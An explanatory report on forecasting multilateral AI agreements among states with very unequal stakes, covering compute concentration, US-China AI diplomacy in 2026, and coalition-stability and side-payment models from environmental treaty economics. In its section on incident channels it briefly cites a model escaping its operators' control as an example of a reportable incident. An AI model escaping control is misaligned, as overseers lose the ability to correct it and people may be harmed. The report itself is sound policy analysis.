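# Forecasting multilateral AI agreements among states with very unequal stakes

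## What an AI agreement would cover and who has what at stake

An AI agreement is any commitment between governments about the risks of artificial intelligence, from a hotline for reporting accidents to a binding limit on how large a system anyone may train. States have made few such commitments, and most are voluntary. Forecasting a multilateral agreement means estimating which states will join, what they will promise, and whether they will stay.

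The parties to an AI agreement would be very unequal, which makes one hard to forecast. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports that firms in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, while people in nearly 150 countries use the technology. If something went badly wrong, many of those people would be harmed, and their governments would have had no say in how the models were built.

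Economists and political scientists have a theory of when states with very unequal stakes form a coalition, meaning a group that joins an agreement and acts on it together. That theory can be tested against the treaties on ozone, climate, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons. Forecasters also have their own methods, from simulation models to panels of experts. All of these approaches require knowing what the states would be agreeing to and what each has at stake. A state's stake is what it gains or loses from other states' restraint and from its own.

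### Compute, and why chips are the natural thing to bargain over

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to a huge body of data. The amount of computing used in training is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the running time, and the fraction of that speed developers achieve in practice. Analysts usually count in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. So 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% efficiency perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100s would take 1,000 days to do the same at that efficiency.

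Algorithms and data are easy to copy, and researchers change employers, but a chip sits in one building and comes from one of very few factories. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in its running collection *Geopolitics of AI* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The biggest sites are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading machine of 2030 would hold two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

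Still, compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its training data were better selected. As methods improve, a fixed ceiling on compute allows more capable systems every year. Monitoring only the largest sites would also miss most AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, built or under construction, add up to about 27% of deployed AI compute. Some of those sites are not running yet, so their current share is lower.

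### Four kinds of agreement

An incident channel is the least burdensome provision. Each government names a contact point and warns the other when, for example, a model escapes its operators' control or someone uses one to attack infrastructure. This takes a few officials' time and occasionally causes embarrassment, but it makes each side less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack.

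Shared testing standards require governments to give up more, though how much more depends on the form. Governments give up very little by sharing methods for testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. They would give up more by letting a foreign or international inspector run those tests. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that China cannot accept provisions giving third parties access to model weights and training processes, and American companies regard the same information as proprietary.

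Limits on training are the first kind of agreement that makes a state give up capability it could otherwise have. The limit might apply to the operations in a single training run, the size of a data centre, or a country's total compute. Under a cap of 10^26 operations per run, the 100,000-chip cluster described above would have to stop after 29 days. A state that stops wants to know that its rival has stopped too, so such an agreement depends on verification, the means by which members check that others keep their commitments.

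The most far-reaching kind of agreement would ban certain systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Many in Washington and Beijing believe such a system would give its owner an advantage no rival could match. If they are right, a ban would require both countries to give up the most valuable thing they could gain from AI.

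The ranking holds only when states want what they are giving up. States give up less by banning something none of them intends to build than by accepting a modest limit on training, so the least demanding item in a communiqué can be a ban that sounds like the most ambitious.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Once negotiators settle a treaty's text, governments sign it. Signature does not normally bind a state to the treaty's terms, although under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after its legislature approves. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour, which in practice requires support from both parties. The treaty enters into force, becoming binding on the states that have ratified it, usually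 after a set number of ratifications.

A treaty's drafters choose which states, or how many, must ratify it before it enters into force, and that choice can determine whether it ever does. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons required ratification by any 50 states and entered into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed state. If an AI treaty required ratification by the United States and China, either could block it, but if it required any 50 states, it could become binding only on countries that together own almost no compute.

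Governments can also skip all of this and make a political commitment in a joint statement or a pair of press releases. That takes days instead of years, but the next leader can drop it just as fast. The American and Chinese commitments on AI in 2026 are of this kind. Forecasting whether there will be an AI agreement is therefore very different from forecasting whether an AI treaty will be in force.

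### Who has what at stake

A state can have four kinds of stake in an AI agreement: its share of frontier capability, its exposure to harm, what it would give up by accepting restraint, and its power to block or enforce the agreement. A state can rank high on one and low on another.

Only the share of frontier capability can be estimated reasonably well, using compute as a proxy, and even those estimates vary with the method. In May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the AI computing clusters that Epoch AI had identified, and China held 15%. Germany, Japan and France, once strong in supercomputing, played marginal roles. A newer Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The gap seems to be widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成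 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported an American share of 78% for the first half of 2026. China holds about 18% by number of chips, but many of those are weaker models. The best available split for the remaining countries is rough. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter drawing on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the European Union under 5% and all others about 5%.

The figure for China is the least reliable. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, some 12% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. China's share would be about 10%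 with the low smuggling estimate and about 17% with the high one. States negotiating an agreement that allotted compute by national share would first quarrel over China's share.

The other three kinds of stake have no comparable statistics, so the entries for them below are judgements.

| | Frontier capability | Exposure to harm | Cost of restraint | Power to block or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
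| United States | About three-quarters of compute | High | Highest: biggest firms, a lead to protect | Very high: chip controls, Security Council veto |
| China | About 10–15% of compute | High | High: could fix it in second place | High: no training limit works without it; Security Council veto |
| Taiwan | Little compute, but makes nearly all leading chips | High, plus the risk of war over the island | Moderate: lost chip sales | High over supply, yet outside most treaties |
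| Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Small | High | Moderate: lost sales of machines, memory, materials | High over supply |
| Other middle powers | Small | High | Low to moderate: few frontier firms, fear of losing access | Moderate: market rules, hosting of data centres |
| States with almost no compute | Close to none | High, with the least means to respond | Low, unless it slows their access | Low alone, more as a voting bloc |

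The exposure column is nearly uniform because a computer virus or an engineered pathogen does not stay in the country where someone made it. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). That warning applies to Malawi as much as to California, but states differ in their ability to cope, and Malawi has no AI laboratory to ask for help.

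Congress can restrain American AI firms without a treaty, but a treaty could also restrain Chinese ones. Chatham House's argument that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty, because it can regulate at home whenever it likes, is therefore only half right. The American incentive depends on whether Washington values Chinese restraint enough to accept limits on its own firms. China's incentive is harder to judge. An equal cap on both countries would stop the American lead from growing, but it would also stop China from closing the gap. Whether Beijing should want one depends on whether it expects to catch up, which outsiders do not know.

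Small states can have a great deal of power to block or enforce an agreement. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply much of the specialised equipment and chemicals. Memory suppliers could limit a country's AI compute by refusing to sell to it. Epoch AI has estimated that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, but it could probably not sign a UN treaty about them, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and it has no UN seat. It would have to take part under another status, as it does in the World Trade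 Organization, where it is a "separate customs territory".

Chips can also be smuggled through countries with little AI capability of their own. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The other middle powers mostly want access to frontier AI. France and Germany lobbied to soften the EU AI Act's rules on large general models for fear of losing competitiveness, and Chatham House finds that anxiety about access to frontier technology has made middle powers less willing to support strict governance. Many developing countries put access to infrastructure, data and computing ahead of writing rules of their own. Developing countries have negotiated on AI at the UN as a bloc of 134, which Tony Oweke, who wrote *The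 UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* for the Council on Foreign Relations, used to represent. An agreement that offered only restraint would have little appeal for such a bloc, but one that included chips or cloud access might have a lot.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have discussed AI mostly bilaterally and alongside trade. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai considers that the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September during consultations on economic and trade issues. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, used those pre-summit meetings to push for an incident channel.

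During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Each government issued its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they nearly match, except that the American text has "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese has "AI". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the American wording does not mean that the talks concern only superintelligence in the technical sense. Both texts commit the parties to "exchange views". On the day of the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026).

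Much about the channel is still unspecified. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, it is hard to show that either side has broken the agreement, which may be part of why both could agree so quickly.

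Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he said humans would be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that the promise covered only "major" military operations. A missile-defence system that fires on its own would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi urged coordination to keep the technology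 under human control, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

That same week, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access to American AI chips, meant to stop buyers from getting round export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, data centres anywhere now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant compute to companies based in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for such chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that they might be diverted. The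 timing is useful to forecasters because it shows the two governments cooperating where they had little to give up while still competing over compute, where they had more to lose.

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. Xi would give up less under such rules than it might appear, since they would constrain the leading country most.

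The wider multilateral effort is at the United Nations, where a 40-member scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July, warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. Days later, governments, companies and academics met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting previewed in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). New co-chairs are now preparing a second one, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose binding rules. Chatham House adds that the UN's consensus decision-making tends to weaken any text to what every member will accept, and that durable governance may emerge only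 after a crisis.

Attention has now moved to the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December, RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump said Xi would attend. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' views issued before the meeting, lists "super intelligence" among its themes. But *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said the American hosts had already cut back the G20's agenda by July and were treating the summit as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting. The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), so the two presidents will be bargaining over tariffs during any discussion of AI in Miami.

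## Free-riding and the size of an agreement that holds without an enforcer

No court can make a government keep a treaty. As Barrett (1995) explains in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, an injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to appear there or accept a punishment. An agreement between governments therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. The main obstacle is free-riding, in which a state benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself.

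In the early 1990s, economists built a simple model of this problem to study pollution treaties. Its result is bleak, and most later theoretical work has been an attempt to avoid it.

### The standard model

In a model of n identical states, each state chooses how much restraint to exercise, for example how far to cut its emissions. Any state's restraint benefits all states equally, but only that state bears the burden. Each state's payoff is b times the total restraint of all states, minus half the square of its own restraint. The squared term makes each extra unit of restraint more burdensome than the one before.

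The states first decide simultaneously whether to join an agreement, then choose how much restraint to exercise. The members choose together to maximise their combined payoff, and each outsider chooses for itself.

It is easiest to start with the second stage. An extra unit of restraint brings an outsider a benefit of b. The extra unit costs it about as much as the number of units it has already undertaken, so it stops at b. In a coalition of k members, the same unit brings b to each of the k, so every member goes on until it reaches kb. Adding up the benefits and subtracting the costs gives:

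- each member's payoff: b²(n − k + k²/2)
- each outsider's payoff: b²(n − k + k² − 1/2)

States outside an agreement always do better than its members, because they get the same benefit and contribute less. A member may still prefer to stay, because the others would respond if it left.

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised these conditions in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, as Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) recount in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*.

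A member that leaves a coalition of k cuts its own restraint from kb to b, which saves it (k² − 1)b²/2. Total restraint falls by 2(k − 1)b, because the leaver cuts its restraint by (k − 1)b and each of the k − 1 remaining members, who now take one state fewer into account, cuts its restraint by b. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1)b² in benefits. Dividing both amounts by (k − 1)b² gives a saving of (k + 1)/2 and a loss of 2, so a member gains by leaving whenever k is greater than 3.

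Joining is the same calculation in reverse. A second state gains by joining the first, a third is indifferent, and a fourth loses. A coalition of two or three is therefore stable, and Barrett settles the tie by assuming that an indifferent state joins. The limit is three regardless of the number of states, n, or the size of the benefits of restraint, b, because both cancel out of the calculation.

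Large coalitions are hard to sustain without an enforcer because a member's reward for leaving grows with the square of the coalition's size, while the punishment grows only in proportion to it. A large coalition requires a lot from each member, but the remaining members can respond to one departure only by doing slightly less.

### Ten states

Barrett's FAO report works through an example with ten states. The table gives his results with payoffs divided by 400, so that b equals 1.

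| Members | Restraint by each member | Each member gets | A member would get by leaving | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 8 | 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 65.5 | 403 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 | – | 500 |

With three members, each member gets 11.5 and each outsider 15.5. If a fourth state joined, all four members would get 14, which is better for the first three. But the fourth would get less than the 15.5 it gets as an outsider, so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would get 50, more than five times what it gets without an agreement. But any one of them could then get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine carried on.

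The coalition of three achieves 48 of the 405 points that full cooperation would add, or about 12%. That share shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. With 193 states, the membership of the UN, it is about 0.03% under the same formulas.

The three-member limit is not a problem if only two or three states matter, because all of them join. For AI, much depends on how many states' restraint counts. Two countries hold most of the compute, and they are not identical to the other states or to each other.

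The model also doesn't determine which three states join. All ten want the agreement to exist, but each would rather stay outside it. Barrett points out that it is not obvious how identical states would sort themselves into members and free-riders, and that differences between them make the split easier to explain.

### Why there are large treaties anyway

Other economists reached similar results with different models. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Payments between states could enlarge these coalitions, but only if some states committed themselves to the arrangement. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, modelled a coalition that moves first and outsiders that respond. With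 more than four countries, they found exactly one stable coalition size, always two, three or four members. At that size, members' welfare was close to the lowest it could be at any coalition size.

Real treaties are much bigger than the model predicts. Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, report that the average environmental agreement has 25 members and that more than three-quarters have over five. So either the model is wrong about why states join, or the large treaties achieve little.

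Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that the size of a stable coalition depended heavily on the form of the costs and benefits. With constant unit costs, no agreement held. When each extra unit of restraint brought less benefit than the last, the stable number could be anything from zero to every state, depending on the parameters. But when many states shared the problem, most of them signed only if full cooperation would have been barely better than no cooperation. A long list of signatories therefore suggested that the treaty required little more than its members would have done without it.

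In *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza explain that when cutting pollution is cheap, outsiders adjust more to what the coalition does, which gives a coalition that moves first more influence and lets it grow. But states then also have good reason to cut pollution on their own.

This result comes from models, and Barrett said that other models might give different answers. Still, it should make a forecaster wary of judging a treaty by how many states sign it. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes treaties negotiated by consensus in which every state takes part but free-riding continues because every member promises too little.

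The standard model makes leaving tempting because it assumes that members do whatever is best for the coalition as a whole. Modest targets can work better by attracting more members, a result that *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), an overview of the field, credits to Michael Finus and Stefan Maus. In the ten-state example, suppose members agree to do only 35% of what would be jointly best, and scale that down in proportion if anyone leaves. With all ten inside, each exercises 3.5 units of restraint instead of 10 and gets 28.88. A state that left would get slightly less, 28.85, so it stays. Together the ten get about 289, twice what they get when only three join the ambitious coalition.

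Universal membership survives only if the treaty asks each state for less than about 3.7 times the restraint it would exercise alone, and this limit barely changes as the number of states grows. Full cooperation among ten states requires each to exercise ten times the restraint it would exercise alone, and among 193 states it requires 193 times. With 193 states, a universal treaty that holds would therefore achieve about 3% of the possible gain, which is poor but still about ninety times what three ambitious members would achieve.

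### What happens after a state leaves

The small-coalition result assumes that when a state leaves, the remaining members keep cooperating but do slightly less than before. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assume instead that if any state leaves the full coalition, the agreement collapses and every state goes back to acting alone. A state considering leaving the ten then compares 50 for staying with 9.5 for leaving, instead of 81.5, so it stays. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the two views as the "small stable coalitions" thesis and the "grand stable coalition" thesis.

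The threat is hard to believe. Once one state has left, the nine others get 41.5 points each if they keep cooperating and 9.5 if they stop, so each would lose 32 points to punish the state that left. Barrett lists such a threat among the assumptions that make free-riding disappear by relying on punishments nobody would carry out. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, adds that a theory in which every state joins does little to explain why global environmental cooperation has gone so badly.

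A ratification threshold written into the treaty has a similar effect. The standard model assumes that a treaty binds whoever joins, however few. If the treaty instead enters into force only when all ten states have ratified, each state knows that its refusal would leave everyone with 9.5. A state that ratifies loses nothing if others hold back and gets 50 if they all ratify.

Requiring all ten states to ratify is an improvement, but it has two weaknesses. If nine have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine would each gain 32 points by dropping the requirement and going ahead. A state that expects them to do so will refuse to ratify, because it would get 81.5 as an outsider. The threshold also does nothing to keep members in once the treaty is in force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership has fallen below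 the number needed for entry into force, unless its text provides otherwise. A lower threshold brings back the original problem. If eight ratifications are enough, the eight members get 34 each and the two outsiders get 65.5, so every state has a reason to wait for others to go first.

When one state leaves an agreement, the remaining members may all carry on, all give up, or split, with some leaving too. States in the standard model are short-sighted because each compares its current payoff with its payoff immediately after leaving. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis gave states foresight, so that each considers the further exits its departure would set off.

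In the ten-state example, foresight makes coalitions of three, five and eight stable. A member of a coalition of five would get 21.5 by leaving if the other four stayed together. But a coalition of four is not stable, so another member would leave too, and the first leaver would get 15.5 outside a coalition of three, less than the 17.5 it had as a member. In the same way, a departure from eight would set off exits until five were left, and the first leaver would get 29.5 instead of 34. A coalition of all ten is still unstable, because one exit would shrink it only to eight, and the first leaver would get 65.5, more than it would get by staying. Eight states would achieve about three-quarters of the possible gain, so assuming foresight changes the forecast from hopeless to fairly good. Foresight also requires every government to work out the whole chain of exits correctly and to believe that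 the others have done so too.

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, distinguished whether an agreement among all states would last from whether states would ever reach it, which earlier work had often conflated. In his model, states look ahead as they sign agreements, build larger ones on top of them, and cancel them. He proved that a global agreement, once reached, lasts however much states care about the future. His proof that they will reach one covers only special cases, such as when there are just three states, when they give the future little weight, or when their disputes over dividing the gains are small compared with the gains. Whether states in other cases could keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever is still an open question.

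The first result comes partly from the model's rule that one state's withdrawal cancels the global agreement for everyone. Most treaties let a state leave while the others carry on. Reaching the agreement in the model also depends heavily on states being able to make unlimited payments to one another.

### When states meet again

In the standard model, states choose once, but governments deal with each other for decades. If the game repeats, a state that cheats can suffer for it later.

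In the ten-state example, suppose all ten cooperate until somebody cheats and then never cooperate again. A state that secretly shows only as much restraint as an outsider gets 90.5 in that round, because the other nine are still doing their full share. In every later round it gets 9.5 instead of 50. It gains 40.5 once and then loses 40.5 per round, so cheating brings no net gain if the state values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. Barrett shows in the FAO report that this threshold is one half for any number of states. Few governments are more impatient than that, so repetition seems to solve the problem completely.

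Barrett's objection is that the states would renegotiate. After one cheated, all ten would face 9.5 a round for ever unless they forgave the cheater and went back to 50. Each would know this in advance, so the threat of permanent punishment would not deter anyone. When he allowed only punishments that states would not want to renegotiate, large groups could still sustain full cooperation in some cases, but these again tended to be cases where cooperation mattered less. In one set of calculations, cutting the unit cost of restraint from 0.99 to 0.65 raised the largest workable group from 67 states to 102, while his measure of the gains from cooperating fell from 0.49 to 0.21. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that the largest workable group can be fewer than three states for some problems and 200 or more for others.

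Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter states from leaving needs nothing more to deter them from cheating, because a member can gain no more by breaking its promises than by acting as an outsider. Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because a cheat can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. The example favours Harstad's view. A state that openly leaves the ten gets 81.5, since the others immediately cut back, while one that cheats in secret gets 90.5. The difference disappears only if the others can see the violation straight away, so verification matters even in an agreement that no state wants to leave.

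Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found a punishment that members would want to carry out. In their model, states also invest in clean technology, which lowers the cost of limiting emissions later, and members decide how long their agreement will last. The treaty can include limits on emissions but not commitments to invest.

A state that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others will ask it to cut more. Knowing this, states invest little when a new negotiation is close, which economists call a hold-up problem. Members of a large coalition avoid the problem by signing a long agreement. But if one expected member stays out, the others would rather sign for a single period and wait for it to come back. Investment then falls everywhere, which also hurts the state that stayed out. The threat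 is credible because the members wait out of self-interest, not to punish anyone.

In Harstad's model, more than three states join only if the treaty cannot dictate investment and nobody fixes its length in advance. Even then, the result depends on how the cost of clean technology compares with the cost of consuming less. If a payoff in the next period is worth 90% of one now, Harstad's formulas allow ten states to hold together as long as that ratio is no higher than about 1.16. For 39 states, the ratio has to fall between about 0.93 and 0.95, and 40 states cannot hold together at any ratio. Agreements of two or three states remain possible throughout, so the model shows that a large coalition can last but does not predict that one will form.

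The mechanism also depends on clean technology taking a long time to build. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) added a second kind of clean technology that states can install quickly. If it is cheap enough, a short agreement no longer discourages the investment that matters, so states lose little by staying out and large-scale participation is no longer possible.

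## Unequal stakes and side payments

When states in the standard model have unequal stakes, an agreement can raise its members' combined payoff but leave one member worse off. That state will refuse to join unless the others compensate it with a side payment, such as money, technology, security guarantees or market access.

### Two unequal states

Suppose there are only two states, with stakes b = 4 and b = 1. Acting alone, each exercises restraint up to its own stake, so total restraint is 5 units. The high-stake state gets 4 × 5 − 4²/2 = 12 and the low-stake state gets 1 × 5 − 1²/2 = 4.5.

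If they form a coalition, each unit of restraint is worth 5 to the pair, so each state exercises 5 units, for a total of 10. The high-stake state then gets 40 − 12.5 = 27.5 and the low-stake state gets 10 − 12.5 = −2.5. Their combined payoff rises from 16.5 to 25, but the low-stake state refuses because it would exercise five times as much restraint as before, mostly for the other's benefit.

A payment of 7 would bring the low-stake state back to 4.5. The high-stake state could pay up to 15.5 before it would do better alone. Any payment between 7 and 15.5 makes both better off, and the amount they agree on depends on how well each bargains.

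The states could also avoid a payment by asking less of the low-stake state. If the treaty requires 5 units from the high-stake state and 2 from the low-stake state, their payoffs are 15.5 and 5, and both do better than they would alone. But their combined payoff is 20.5, so a deal without a payment captures only about half the possible gain.

### When payments can hold a coalition together

A member's outside option is what it would get by leaving while the others carried on, and the others must offer it at least that much to keep it in. Payments can keep every member in if the coalition's total payoff covers the sum of its members' outside options, a condition economists call potential internal stability. Otherwise, any division of the payoff leaves at least one member better off outside.

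According to Finus and McGinty's *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (2015), three groups of economists independently worked out the payment rule that goes with this test. Each member receives its outside option plus a share of what is left over.

The table shows what happens as the state with a stake of 4 adds partners with a stake of 1.

| Low-stake partners | Coalition's total payoff | Sum of outside options | Least each partner would accept | Most the high-stake state would pay in total |
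|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 16.5 | 7 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 54 | 45 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 3 | 98 | 99.5 | 15 | 43.5 |

The high-stake state can keep two partners but not three. Three partners would need 45 in total, and it would leave rather than pay more than 43.5. Each partner needs a larger payment as the coalition grows, because a larger coalition exercises more restraint, which makes it more attractive to stand outside and benefit. Other states outside the coalition don't change the result, because in this model they exercise the same restraint whatever the coalition does.

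The same algebra gives a rule for any set of stakes. Payments can hold a coalition of m members together if the sum of their squared stakes, divided by the square of their total stake, is at least (m − 2)/(2m − 3). The first ratio is a standard measure of concentration, which equals 1/m when all stakes are equal and approaches 1 when one state has nearly everything. Equal states meet the condition only up to m = 3, so payments do not raise their limit of three. But the threshold never exceeds one half, so a state with about 71% of the total stake could hold any number of partners. To hold the other 192 UN members, if their stakes were equal, a state would need a stake about 461 times as large as each of theirs.

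### Which inequalities help

Finus and McGinty report that economists long believed unequal states would form smaller coalitions than identical ones, because members who got less than their fair share of the gains would leave. That belief was about agreements without payments. Barrett argued in 2001 that inequality and payments complement each other, and most later work supports this. In *Can international environmental cooperation be bought?*, Fuentes-Albero and Rubio (2010) found that payments could buy more cooperation when environmental damage was more unequal across states. But when states differed only in the cost of cutting pollution, inequality made no important difference.

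The example suggests why damage matters so much. If the partners with a stake of 1 had no stake at all, each would cost 8 to recruit, however many had already joined, because it would gain nothing from the others' restraint and so could not free-ride on it. Each partner's extra 4 units of restraint would be worth 16 to the high-stake state. Payments therefore work best when one state cares a great deal and the rest hardly care.

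Without payments, unequal states can form a large coalition, but it may achieve little. In *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012) modeled countries that differ in both the damage they suffer and the benefits they get from emitting, and found large stable coalitions. As Grabisch and colleagues point out, these coalitions have to include countries that benefit a lot from emitting and suffer little damage, and such countries contribute little.

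Something similar happens in the two-state example if restraint costs the low-stake state ten times as much per unit. A coalition that assigns the work to whichever state can do it most cheaply now asks the low-stake state for half a unit instead of five. That state joins without being paid, since it gets 4.25 inside and 4.05 outside. Its contribution rises by only 0.4 units when it joins, though a count of signatures would treat it the same as the other member.

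Finus and McGinty (2019) are more optimistic. They found that a coalition of all states can be stable without payments, and achieve a great deal, if the states that gain most are also those that can act most cheaply. With payments, many more distributions of costs and benefits can support such a coalition, especially very skewed ones. For journal publication, they changed the paper's subtitle from "Diversity Pays!" to "Diversity may pay!", which is closer to what the model supports.

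These results are discouraging for AI. Capability and the cost of restraint are extremely concentrated, but side payments depend on unequal exposure to harm, and exposure to harm from AI is nearly uniform. However, governments act on the exposure they perceive, which may differ between countries much more than actual exposure does.

### Payments in five climate models

*The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions* (Lessmann, Kornek et al., 2015) applied the test to five numerical models of the world economy and climate, each with 6 to 13 regions. Without payments, no stable coalition in any model had more than three members. The study measured how much of the welfare gap between no cooperation and full cooperation the best coalition could close. Payments raised that share from 3% to 68% in one model, from 9% to 47% in another, and from 5% to 38% in a third, for which the study tested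 only seven coalitions. In a fourth model, payments could keep every region in the coalition. In the fifth, which assumes low climate damage, the best coalition could close only 11% of the gap even with payments.

These results are much better than the standard model's, partly because real regions are so unequal. They are also somewhat optimistic, because each model treats a region such as Europe or "rest of the world" as a single government and so leaves out free-riding within it.

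Payments have to be designed to stop members leaving. Lessmann and colleagues also tried familiar fairness rules, giving regions tradable emission permits in proportion to, for example, their population or past emissions. Without any payments, one model had 54 coalitions that no member wanted to leave. Under the four fairness rules, it had between four and six. The number rose in only one case, from 5 to 16, when permits were shared by past emissions in another model. An AI agreement that allotted compute by population might win many votes at the UN, but these results suggest it would give the states with the most compute good reason to leave.

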